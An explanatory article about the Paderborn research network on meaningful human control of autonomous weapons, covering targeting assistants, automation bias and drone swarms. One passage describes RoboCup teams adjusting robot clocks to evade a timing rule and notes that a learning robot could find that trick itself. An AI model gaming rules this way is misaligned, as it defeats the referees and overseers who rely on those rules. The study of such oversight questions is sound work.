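# Jens Hälterlein and the Paderborn project on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

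## The research network and Hälterlein's place in it

Jens Hälterlein is a sociologist who studies military uses of artificial intelligence. His field is science and technology studies (STS), which looks at how technologies and societies shape each other. He did his work on weapons at Paderborn University in western Germany, where he helped to coordinate a research network on the subject. Hälterlein thinks that people, software, data and screens act together in autonomous weapons, and that any control belongs to the whole arrangement. Public debate is mostly about whether the human or the machine decides to kill, and he thinks this framing misses how the weapons work.

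### Loops and meaningful control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Paderborn University's *Under control?*, the press release that announced the network, cited UN reports of the use of such weapons in Libya in March 2020. The Libyan case remains unconfirmed, but in 2023 the Ukrainian drone company Saker announced that it had autonomous drones in action.

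Writers on these weapons classify them by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack, as when a drone pilot studies a vehicle on a screen before releasing a missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone supervises and can abort. Some warships carry such guns, which fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. With a human out of the loop, people only set the criteria beforehand. For example, a crew may launch a munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar signal matching its list.

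Real systems can fall between these labels. In *Humanity in War?*, the legal scholars Beck and Barlag (2024) use a finer, five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, the human picks the target. At the second, the system suggests several targets. At the third, the system picks one and waits for the order to attack. At the fourth, it attacks unless the human objects. At the fifth, the human has no chance to intervene.

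Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power to intervene that they can answer for each use of force. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate through a series of papers. The organisation argued in them that international law should require such control over individual attacks. A minister who approves a whole campaign does not satisfy this demand, because it applies to each attack. An operator who presses a button on a machine's recommendation with no time to check it does not satisfy it either.

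It is much less clear what would count as meaningful human control. The title of Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* fairly describes the state of the concept. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction*, a project description from one of Paderborn's partners, states more bluntly that the phrase has a calming effect on public debate and that it often remains vague what makes control "meaningful" in a concrete case.

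### Autonomy without a separate decider

Hälterlein and his Paderborn colleague Jutta Weber criticise more than the debate's vagueness. They argue that the promise of independent machines and the demand for an independent human to keep them in check both rest on a mistaken idea of autonomy. In *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* (2024), they take their alternative from feminist science and technology studies (STS) of the 1980s, above all from Lucy Suchman and Donna Haraway.

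Suchman, an anthropologist, watched people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The system had to infer what they were trying to do from the few actions it could register, following them, as Suchman put it, "through a very small keyhole". The users adapted to the copier, guessed at its logic and found ways round it. Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* attacked the boundary between organism and machine more generally. Hälterlein and Weber conclude from both that autonomy arises in human-machine assemblages and is never a quality of a person or machine alone. An assemblage is people, software, data, interfaces and organisations treated as one acting whole, with agency spread across it. Its parts are not equal, because a user can improvise, while a machine can perceive and respond only within the limits of its programming.

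Drone warfare is their example. In a "signature strike" an air force kills people because their behaviour fits a pattern, sometimes without knowing who they are. Video feeds, satellite links, data-mining software and the people who chose the categories all help to turn someone into a node in a suspected terrorist network and then into a target. Asking whether the pilot or the computer decided leaves most of that out. Calling the system "autonomous" hides even more, including the engineers, the selection of the data and the routine maintenance.

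One worry is that if agency is spread over everybody, nobody is responsible. The network's stated position, in BMBF's conference announcement *Imaginations of Autonomy*, is that responsibility can only stay with humans. This is more an assertion than an argument. Hälterlein and Weber concede as much, writing that it is an open question how to hold people accountable without returning to the picture of the separate decider. The idea of an assemblage is a way of describing things, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful if it helps identify failures that people miss when they ask "who decides?"

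### Five universities

Weber, a professor of media sociology, heads the network, whose full name is "Meaningful Human Control. Autonomous Weapon Systems between Regulation and Reflection" (MEHUCO, also written MeHuCo). It began in April 2022 with a four-year term and about 2.25 million euros from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), or about 112,000 euros a year for each of the five universities if split evenly. Paderborn University's official project page, *Meaningful Human Control*, lists three aims: to put the scattered concepts of the weapons debate into their historical and cultural context, to develop a concept of "socio-material agency" (the capacity to act that people and things have jointly), and to bring the results into public discussion.

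Paderborn's subproject is called "Swarm technologies. Control and autonomy in complex weapon systems". The University of Bonn worked on the interface between human and machine, and lawyers at Hannover worked on criminal responsibility. A group at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfenbüttel handled the engineering. The University of Hamburg was the fifth member, but its part in the work is less well documented.

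Most of the work is textual analysis. Hälterlein reads what armed forces, companies and research agencies publish about their systems and asks what idea of control it contains. His 2024 conference paper, *Robotic swarms, the military, and the question of (more-than-)human control*, is based on two military research and development projects. The Bonn group also studies fiction about autonomous weapons, and workshops brought the disciplines together. This kind of evidence can show how designers picture the operator, but not what operators do in combat.

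The network also wanted an audience outside the universities. At its launch it planned a documentary film and "walkshops" with security politicians, but it is unclear whether either came about. The network did deliver its planned academic output (articles, an edited volume and several conferences) and its fellowships for researchers from the Global South. The fellowships offered 5,000 euros plus travel for four weeks in Germany in April and May 2024, according to NOC Anmeldung's *Short-term fellowship in Germany (Global South perspectives) April/May 2024*, a notice on an academic mailing list. Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control* (2024) reports that four fellows, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, came to Paderborn that May.

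One of the four visitors, Ishmael Bhila, stayed to write his doctorate with Weber. *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024) examines why small states from the Global South struggle to take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That is a more lasting result than most month-long visits produce, but one month for four people is a thin basis for the network's hope of a debate less dominated by Western positions.

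*Mediensoziologie*, the web page of Weber's group at Paderborn University, lists a second funding term for MEHUCO from April 2026 to March 2028. The new project description starts from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where AI-based weapons are already in intensive use.

### What the partners found

Beck and Barlag ask whom a court should punish when a partly automated weapon kills civilians unlawfully. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and Germany's code of crimes against international law, it is normally the last human involved, who authorised the attack or failed to stop it. Causation is easy to prove because the person's act need only have been necessary for the result, and pressing a button is enough. The requirement to prove intent gives the operator little protection either. Operators still fire on purpose even if they have only a few seconds, cannot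 check the data and know they would have to justify overruling a machine that later proved right.

The law can therefore convict a person who had very little say in what happened. Beck and Barlag want to add a further condition, effective control, and they regard meaningful human control as a promising way to define it. They draw on the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who breaks meaningful human control down into awareness, "weaponeering" (using the weapon so that it has the desired effect), control of the context, predictability and accountability. However, Hälterlein and Weber end their article in the same journal by doubting that real control over AI-assisted targeting is feasible. If they are right, few operators would meet the new condition, and courts would rarely convict them. Someone would still have to answer for the deaths, but Beck and Barlag's proposal does not identify who.

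Giffhorn and Gerndt (2024) at Ostfalia studied control through robot football in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems*. They chose RoboCup's humanoid league because it is a physical contest with rules, a referee and a strong wish to win. Its robots are fully autonomous and play under adapted FIFA rules. Two robots fighting over the ball must separate within 15 seconds. Each robot keeps its own time, so the one that reaches the limit first backs off and may concede a goal. Human teams noticed this and adjusted their robots' clocks because they preferred a possible penalty to a likely goal against them.

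A learning robot could have found the same trick by itself. Giffhorn and Gerndt ask whether the programmer, the operator who put the robot in that situation, or the robot would then be accountable, but they do not settle the question. The example is still good because the rule is bent under the pressure to win, although nobody intends a foul and nothing malfunctions. They also describe a trade-off that recurs throughout the debate, between systems that learn but are hard to explain and systems that people can fully follow but that do not learn. It is unclear how far any of this applies to war, since a football pitch has no civilians on it and a referee can see most of what happens.

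The Bonn group, around Thomas Christian Bächle and Christoph Ernst, asks where a person can intervene, who decided this, and how the screen and controls implement it. Ernst has written about Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, even though humans were in the loop throughout. The ship's combat system had tracked the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The University of Bonn's *Research* page also lists a comparison of American and Chinese military policy, in which Bächle and Jascha Bareis treat "autonomous weapons" as a signal in the rivalry between the two states. Bächle and Bareis also edited the volume described in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Hälterlein contributed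 a chapter to the volume, which starts from the premise that these weapons are a blend of existing technology and visions of what it will one day do.

Weber studies how people imagine drone swarms. Disruption Network Lab's conference programme, *Investigating the Kill Cloud*, summarises the debate she examines. Military strategists borrow ideas from biology and complexity theory and expect swarms to have a new degree of autonomy. Critics respond that complex swarm behaviour is fundamentally unpredictable, so a human on the loop cannot sensibly bear responsibility for it.

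Weber also criticises films like *Terminator*, which present a conscious, evil machine. She thinks they exaggerate what the software can do and make the whole danger easy to dismiss as fantasy. She prefers *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 video by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. In it, small drones use face recognition to kill students whom somebody has selected based on their social media profiles. The drones only follow criteria that people gave them, and the threat comes from how many of them one buyer can launch. Weber is right that this is closer to the engineering, but *Slaughterbots* is a campaign film and is not evidence of how likely its scenario is.

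### Two conferences in 2024

Weber and Hälterlein organised the network's first conference, "Imaginations of Autonomy", at Paderborn from 22 to 24 May 2024. Its thesis was that the autonomy of weapons is imagined but has real effects, because promises of precision strikes and of fighting "at machine speed" justify arms contracts and make diplomacy look like a poor investment. The programme included artistic contributions and a robotic performance. At a workshop beforehand, Christoph Marischka of the German Information Center on Militarization (IMI) gave a paper on AI in the war in Gaza, according to IMI's *AI-based Targeting* (2024).

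Several speakers from May, including Suchman, met again at "Investigating the Kill Cloud" in Berlin, from 29 November to 1 December. Tatiana Bazzichelli of the Disruption Network Lab, which puts on events about technology and politics, curated the conference in collaboration with Weber, and Paderborn's swarm project was a partner. The term "kill cloud" comes from Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, two whistleblowers from the American drone programme. It refers to the worldwide network of sensors, data links and software behind the single drone that the public sees, and is very close to what Hälterlein and Weber call an assemblage. Ling spoke at the conference, as did researchers on automated surveillance and targeted killing in Gaza.

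Other parts of the network held their own events. HIIG's *AI and warfare* announced a conference that Bonn and HIIG ran in Berlin that October. BMBF's *The Promises of Algorithmic Warfare and their World-Making Effects* covers a later conference on the promises used to sell military AI, including the promise that it will remain controllable.

### From surveillance cameras to weapons

Hälterlein worked on policing before he turned to weapons. He studied sociology, political science and philosophy at Jena, and his early writing is about consumption and its critics. In 2011 he joined a project at Potsdam on software that recognises patterns and tracks people in video footage, then moved to the Technical University of Berlin for a European project on ethics and privacy in video analysis, according to the University of Freiburg's *Dr. Jens Hälterlein*. At Freiburg he worked on a disaster-relief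 project and later led one on artificial intelligence in civil security.

His publications, listed by Paderborn University, follow the same path. A 2021 article on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime, distinguishes programs based on social-science models from those based on "social physics" or machine learning. The distinction is relevant to whether a police officer can understand why the software picked a particular street. A handbook chapter on facial recognition in law enforcement followed in 2023.

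In both technologies, a program sorts people or places and an official acts on the result. The official's judgement depends on both what the program has flagged and what it has left out. Targeting software works the same way, but there is far less chance of correcting a mistake afterwards. Hälterlein and Weber cite the policing article when they ask whether anyone can still make such systems comprehensible and assign accountability for them. Hälterlein has since written about military robot swarms and about AI targeting support in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European network of fighter aircraft and drones.

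Hälterlein's current role is uncertain. A biography in Berliner Gazette's *Jens Hälterlein* lists drone swarms and the ethical regulation of military AI as his current research, and Paderborn University's *Staff at the Department of Media Studies*, an undated web page, lists him as a research associate. However, Paderborn University advertised a post starting in April 2026 for someone to coordinate MEHUCO, lead it jointly with Weber and research how military AI gains legitimacy, which is close to the job he had been doing. The group's current team list omits him, but it also omits Weber, so it is weak evidence that he has left.

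## Why an AI targeting assistant may not leave the operator in control

Hälterlein's most detailed case concerns decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend options, such as targets, to a human operator who is free to refuse them. In *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber use the example of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to argue that the operator may have very little control despite being in the loop.

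### A combat system that lost its fighter

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined later. The plan for about 2040 was a crewed fighter accompanied by drones called remote carriers, carrying sensors or weapons. A secure data network called the "combat cloud" would connect them with each other and with older aircraft. It would also contain decision support software to speed up the "OODA loop", the military's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

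Chancellor Merz and President Macron gave up the joint fighter in June 2026 because Airbus and France's Dassault Aviation could not agree on how to build it. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, valued the project at 100 billion euros and reported that the combat cloud might keep the FCAS name, mainly to save face. A German official quoted in AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) called this network the "actual core of FCAS" and promised to continue it. But money is a problem because the existing contracts end in 2026, according to Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*.

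Germany has not chosen a replacement aircraft. Linnemann (2026) reported in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that defence minister Boris Pistorius wants to decide on a direction by the end of March 2027. Germany could join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or start a new European one with Spain and perhaps Sweden. Hälterlein and Weber's argument still mostly holds after the collapse, because the software they criticise is part of the cloud and would raise the same problems with a different aircraft.

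FCAS also had an ethics forum from early on. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, and Airbus Defence and Space, a main contractor, founded a working group on responsible technology in 2019. It brings together ministry officials, academics, think tanks and churches. Hälterlein and Weber's description of the group as purely German is nearly right, though it welcomed its first Spanish participant, a colonel, in October 2021, according to minutes from FCAS Forum (2021).

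Airbus wrote a white paper in connection with the group. *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (FCAS Forum, 2021) applies the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI to eight selected uses of AI in FCAS. In it, Airbus promised to keep the whole system under the control of an "informed, aware, and accountable human operator". Hälterlein and Weber set out to test that promise.

### What the operator sees

The working group's Ethical AI Demonstrator is a simulation in which air force personnel can try out AI-assisted targeting. Its main advocate is Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch 2022) describes a mission to destroy enemy air defences. A remote carrier flies ahead with cameras and with sensors that pick up electronic signals. The operator has to find and identify all the relevant vehicles with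 and without AI support, so that the two can be compared.

Hälterlein and Weber analyse a scene in which an aerial image shows two vehicles. The software has given each one a label and a probability, 83 percent for one and 79 percent for the other. A smaller window enlarges the first vehicle, which the software has classified as a Russian SA22 Greyhound, a mobile air-defence system also called Pantsir-S1. Red squares mark two details on it, labelled "cannon" and "radar".

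Green ticks also appear next to "RoE" (rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force) and "SIGINT" (signals intelligence). The operator can confirm the target or click buttons such as "Edit", "Review" and "Investigate" to find out more.

Koch designed the additional checks to magnify the vehicle and highlight the parts that the AI had recognised, to show which sensor was decisive, and to test the target against the rules of engagement that an algorithm can handle. He warns that soldiers should not confirm a recommendation just because they trust the system. His critics agree, but disagree with him about whether this screen can prevent that.

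The scene is from 2021, and members of the working group raised some of the same objections when they first saw it. One pointed out that nothing explained why the AI classified the vehicle as an SA22. Others were unsure what an operator should do with a percentage, since rules of engagement never specify one. The presenters replied that the scene was a mock-up and a very first step.

Hälterlein and Weber still used it as their evidence in 2024, although the developers had already reported further work, described in FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023). There is little public trace of the demonstrator after 2024, and it is unclear what has become of it.

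### Time, trust and thresholds

Hälterlein and Weber first argue that the software is meant to make the loop faster, so operators who use most of the available checks on most of the vehicles lose much of the time that the automation saved. If operators skip the checks, they have to trust the system, and Hälterlein and Weber see no reason to think that FCAS would make fewer errors than other weapons of this kind.

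They then ask what an operator would learn from the checks. The red squares meant to explain the label are further outputs of the same software. They do not show the operator how it concluded that one shape is a radar, or that this radar and this cannon belong to an SA22 and not to some other vehicle. A full explanation would have to cover the data and how the software processes it. Few soldiers could follow it, and if the software is a neural network, which learns its own patterns from examples, even experts cannot trace in detail how it reached a result. Koch's side largely concedes this. In slides in *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS*, Grohs and Koch (2023) call AI too complex to understand fully and present explainable AI as a way to plausibility, which is a more modest goal.

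The scene is also unusually easy. A busy street could contain dozens of civilian, friendly and enemy vehicles, and an operator in a hurry could not look at a label for each. The software would have to select which vehicles to highlight, so somebody would have to set the probability threshold for highlighting one. A lower threshold would catch more targets but produce more false alarms.

Much depends on this number. Suppose 100 vehicles are in view, 10 of them are targets, and each check takes 20 seconds.

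| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Real targets among them | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 15 |
| Targets missed | 4 | 1 |
| Time to check every flagged vehicle | 2 min 40 s | 8 min |

Checking all 100 vehicles would take more than 33 minutes, so the software saves a lot of time even if the operator reviews everything it flags. To that extent, Hälterlein and Weber overstate the loss of speed. However, the operator saves this time by ignoring the unflagged vehicles, which include the missed targets. With the high threshold, a flawless review would remove both false alarms but still leave four air-defence systems free to fire. With the low threshold, the software finds three of those four, but the review takes three times as long, and an operator who accepted every flag without review would wrongly attack 15 vehicles instead of 2.

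Hälterlein and Weber call the choice of threshold arbitrary. That is a bit strong, because planners can estimate the harm each kind of error would do and choose accordingly. But they would be weighing civilian deaths against lost aircraft, and the operator may have no part in that decision. Koch acknowledges that a numerical threshold might imply that it is acceptable to attack two civilians in every 100 attacks. He also cites the military's own reporting terms, in which "probable" means more than 90 percent and "likely" means 30 to 90 percent, the range that includes the SA22.

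### The evidence on automation bias

The last step in the argument is automation bias, the psychological tendency to accept a machine's recommendation or to overlook what it does not flag. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation makes an "error of commission", which in the example turns a false alarm into an attack. An operator who overlooks a target because the machine gave no warning makes an "error of omission". The threshold therefore influences which mistake the operator is likely to make. Hälterlein and Weber suspect that a figure like 83 percent makes the problem worse because it looks objective.

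They rely on older research for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. The people with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed many such studies and found that this bias depends partly on the degree of automation, and that training and explicit instructions to verify do not prevent it. They also found that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator would not necessarily prevent it.

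The military case comes from Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems. She names automation bias as one contributor to two incidents in the Iraq War, in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. (Hälterlein and Weber date them to 2004, but they happened in 2003.) At the working group's meeting in March 2023, someone cited the Patriot as a reassuring precedent. According to the minutes, it had run highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions, and humans performed the critical functions. Both incidents happened within those 30 years, and having humans perform the critical functions did not prevent them.

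All of these studies are older than the demonstrator, so they don't show how large the bias would be with magnified images and highlighted parts. Koch's design could help measure this. The same operators would search for vehicles with and without the AI, so researchers could count the errors it prevents and the new ones it causes. His paper proposes this comparison but reports no results.

A test described by Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German air force, shows why such a comparison is needed. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview with Rieks and Koch in the same issue of Ethics and Armed Forces, he says that operators in a test of AI for operational planning confirmed they would always have made the same choice as the AI. Rieks worried that such an AI was too unoriginal to be a useful adviser. But if the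 operators had already seen its suggestion, automation bias could have led them to agree, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the AI was right.

### Koch's answer: responsibility further back

In the interview, Koch in effect replies to Hälterlein and Weber's article, though he does not discuss it. He describes a frigate under attack from missiles that skim the sea. The crew sees them so late that the ship's defences have to assess the threat and assign weapons fully automatically. But the commander switched the system on deliberately, and would not do so during Kiel Week, a sailing festival. Others had set its parameters beforehand, in mission planning, development and research. "The responsibility never lies with the machine," Koch concludes, but with whoever uses, builds and designs it.

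This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that control requires a human decision in the final second. It also resembles Hälterlein and Weber's view that agency is spread across people and machines. But Koch thinks that good design can ensure that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible, while Hälterlein and Weber think that the complexity of this arrangement makes it hard to say who that is. They also think it is inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for errors that the data, the threshold and the screen helped to produce. Criminal law is awkward for Koch because responsibility under it normally falls on the last human involved, who is the operator.

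The frigate is also a favourable case because, on the open sea, almost anything that approaches at missile speed just above the water is a missile. The commander can therefore judge in advance what the system will shoot at. A commander who switches on a targeting assistant over a city knows much less about what it will find. The decision to activate it still matters, but it leaves open which vehicles on a particular street are military.

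Rieks adds that people can do harm by overruling a machine. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller's instruction conflicted with the automatic collision warning. Rieks prefers to let the machine work largely by itself while the human can always override it. He admits that this operator is in a "lose-lose situation", because people will blame them for trusting the AI if it was wrong and for ignoring it if it was right. He proposes that the AI indicate how certain it is, as the 83 percent on the screen already does, and that the armed forces accept that it will make mistakes.

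### Could testing stand in for explanation?

Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful control is impossible unless armed forces give up the benefits of acceleration. This is well argued. The amount that checks slow operations will vary, but careful human judgement takes time with any interface, and the pressure to skip it will be greatest in the fast battles for which FCAS was intended.

They then add that real control does not seem feasible even for armed forces willing to slow down, however much time the operator has. This is a much stronger claim, and it rests mainly on the opacity of neural networks and on one scene from a mock-up. An operator can find out whether a vehicle is an SA22 without knowing how the software identified it as one. With enough time, the operator could send a drone closer, compare other sensors or ask a human analyst.

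The presenters, however, told the working group in 2021 that the German air force considered it hopeless to recognise the target in that scene without AI. Where that is true and no better image is available, extra time is of little use. Removing the AI would not restore control either, because the operator would be left guessing.

Testing can also justify trust. People rely on many things they cannot explain, and Koch compares a soldier's relationship with AI to a hunter's with a trained dog. He hopes for a "gray box" that is partly understood, and his 2022 paper calls for simulations, real-life trials, third-party audits and operator training. Rieks points to aviation, where authorities approve aircraft after tests have shown that critical parts very rarely fail. A measured error rate can be more useful than an explanation. An operator knows what a score of 83 percent means if the software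 has been right in 83 of every 100 cases with that score, whereas a convincing red square may mark a wrong answer.

Such a rate holds only under conditions like those of the test. In the invented example, three out of four vehicles flagged at the high threshold were real targets. On a street where 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, only about one flagged vehicle in five would be a real target, even if the software recognised targets and rejected other vehicles exactly as well as before. This is because there would be many more harmless vehicles for it to flag by mistake. An enemy will also try to change the conditions on purpose, with decoys or manipulated signals, a problem that does not arise with engine parts. Grohs and Koch's slides list vulnerability to such attacks among AI's weaknesses, and members of the working group noted that military data for training and testing are limited.

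So testing could probably justify relying on a targeting assistant for a narrow task, such as finding air-defence vehicles in open country, if operators know which conditions it was tested in and can refuse to use it in others. They would then have real but limited control, which Hälterlein and Weber's stronger claim rules out. FCAS was meant to cover much more than one narrow task. Rieks concedes that AI whose behaviour is not fully predictable contradicts all previous aviation certification principles, and that for networks of many connected systems "we're not there yet".

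## How robot swarms change what control means

A robotic swarm is a network of machines in which no machine controls the others. Each robot follows local rules, reacting to its neighbours and surroundings, and nobody steers the robots individually. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) argues that when armed forces copy this form of organisation from nature, they also copy its unpredictability.

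The article appeared in the European Journal of International Security. Like Hälterlein's earlier work on weapons, it is a close reading of public documents, mostly American, including military doctrine, think-tank reports, news coverage and swarm robotics papers. He restricts the word "swarm" to groups that organise themselves, so a hundred drones with a hundred remote pilots do not count.

### Ants and attack drones

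Hälterlein uses the example of an ant colony, which can find the shortest route to food although no ant compares the routes. Ants leave scent as they walk and tend to follow the strongest scent. If one route is half as long as another, an ant can make twice as many trips on it in the same time, so it collects scent twice as fast. More ants then choose that route and strengthen its scent further. Scent also evaporates, so it fades first on the longer routes, as *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes for Argentine ants. This is emergent behaviour, which arises from many local interactions and is hard to predict from the rules each member follows.

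The same feedback can trap a colony on a bad route. Once a trail is well established, ants seem unable to switch to a shortcut, according to *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*. A few ants may stumble on the better path, but they leave too little scent to draw the others away from the busy one.

Robots can reproduce some ant behaviour with very little programming. In the experiment reported in *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, robots that only wandered at random and avoided obstacles behaved much like Argentine ants at forks in a path, without being programmed to recognise a fork.

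The worry with weapons is that a small change in a swarm can have a large effect. For example, ten attack drones might each be programmed to strike a building unless another drone has reported striking it. While the radios work, one drone strikes. If jamming cuts the links for a few seconds, all ten may strike, even though every drone has followed its rule. Failures can also start when an operator intervenes or when the swarm encounters surroundings that its designers did not expect.

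Hälterlein concludes that the same interactions that make a swarm adaptable also make it dangerous. They let the swarm close a gap after losing a member, but they also let a disturbance spread. He cites the US Defense Science Board, which wrote in 2016 that it would be difficult to know beforehand whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. In the worst case, the swarm would kill civilians or its own side.

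This is right about the feedback, but the claim that swarms "inherit" the risk from nature is a bit misleading. The ten drones would be just as dangerous if their designers had known nothing about ants. The danger depends on how strongly the members of a swarm affect each other and how much harm they can do as a result.

### What armed forces have built

At least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes by 2021, according to a count that Hälterlein cites. In a 2016 test, the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones. By its account, they decided collectively when a mission was complete, flew on to the next one and rearranged themselves after a few appeared to crash. In May 2021 Israel used a swarm from Elbit Systems against Hamas in Gaza to search for targets and relay information. In November 2024 Germany announced that it would send Ukraine 4,000 HX-2 attack drones, which their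 German maker, Helsing, says can form swarms.

Most of these descriptions come from the makers or the armed forces. Hälterlein warns against taking them at face value and uses them mainly as evidence of what the developers promise.

Swarms in combat were still small in 2026. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, distinguishes a swarm from a salvo, in which drones are launched together along pre-programmed routes. Drones in a swarm exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. By this standard, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used swarms at scale by August 2026. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed drones in a single attack, but each generally follows its assigned route. Ukraine has software called Styx, from the company Swarmer, that coordinates drones. An operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones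 can divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves and adjust to losses. However, Militarnyi puts combat deployments at between three and twenty-five drones.

Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems themselves, report in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. These missions were not necessarily swarm attacks. Fink and Westlake say the operator still confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. The HX-2, which the German army was trying out in Lithuania in November 2026, works in a similar way. Its software does much of the finding and assigning of targets, but a human supervises it and approves the steps, according to Wiegold (2026) in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*.

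The United States has had trouble with coordination, which is what makes a group of drones a swarm. It announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles quickly. Hälterlein mentions its contracts for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of them. But the programme failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The White House then requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before. Only about $1 billion of this is in the regular budget, and the rest depends on a separate bill in Congress.

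In November 2026 the Pentagon was still developing software to let one operator direct a mixed drone fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). A new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to reach its initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

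### Are these weapons emergent enough?

It is hard to tell from outside whether a group of machines organises itself. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give the example of six objects moving evenly round a circle. They could be fixed to a merry-go-round, follow six planned routes, or be robots that each turn one way on seeing another robot and the other way on seeing none. Only the robots in the last case organise themselves, but all three cases could look identical to an observer, so a video of drones in perfect formation is weak evidence that the drones are organising themselves.

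Vega and Nowzari propose that a true swarm has several similar members that each sense and act on their surroundings. The members must influence one another, produce a recognisable group behaviour and have no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets this definition, but a drone light show does not. The Shahed attacks do not meet it either, because there is no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets or reorganise an attack among themselves. Styx comes closer, but an operator sets its mission, which counts as outside control on a strict reading.

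That reading would exclude almost any weapon an army would want, since armies give their weapons missions. For Hälterlein's argument, it is more useful to ask what the drones decide collectively, which with Styx is mostly where each drone goes and what it does. If a person has to confirm each target, emergent behaviour may waste drones or miss an enemy, but it can't start an attack by itself. With at most twenty-five drones, one person may well have time to confirm each target, although automation bias could still make the confirmation a formality.

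So his argument applies only weakly to the systems now in combat. It applies much better to the swarms of thousands that the Pentagon wants, and to any swarm that must keep attacking after jamming cuts it off from its operator. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy, so swarms that attack without contact with their operator may arrive well before swarms of thousands.

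### Giving orders to a swarm

Nobody can direct a large swarm robot by robot. A soldier who spent ten seconds on each of 250 robots would need more than 40 minutes. According to Hälterlein, many military thinkers prefer to give the swarm a mission and limits and let it work out how to carry the mission out.

Armies already direct people this way, using an approach called "mission command" that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets constraints and monitors progress, while subordinates make the local decisions. In Hälterlein's account, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that human control over swarms requires a similarly loose form of command, in which a commander supervises the mission and the swarm operates independently within it.

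DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explored this in its OFFSET project (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which Hälterlein had already studied alongside FCAS in his 2024 conference paper. DARPA wanted small infantry units to be able to use swarms of up to 250 robots in cities. The commander would choose from a playbook of tactics, each made up of simple behaviours that programmers can turn into algorithms. For example, an order to surround a building might break down into spreading out, keeping a set distance from neighbours and watching the exits. The swarm would also report back in a form the commander could understand. Because the commander and the swarm influence each other, the developers speak of "teaming" more than of control.

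In another DARPA project, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a group of drones would assess its situation and recommend joint actions for one supervisor to approve or reject. Hälterlein presents both projects as part of the same move towards looser command, but they carry different risks. CODE's supervisor judges each joint action as it comes up, so the main danger is automation bias. OFFSET's commander chooses a tactic before knowing exactly how the robots will carry it out, so the danger is that the tactic will work out differently than expected.

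*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists more direct ways to influence a swarm: broadcasting a command to every robot, selecting a subgroup, adjusting parameters and steering a few designated leaders. But even if every robot follows its command, the swarm as a whole may not behave as the operator intended. For instance, telling every drone to keep a greater distance from its neighbours could split the group in two if some of them then lose radio contact.

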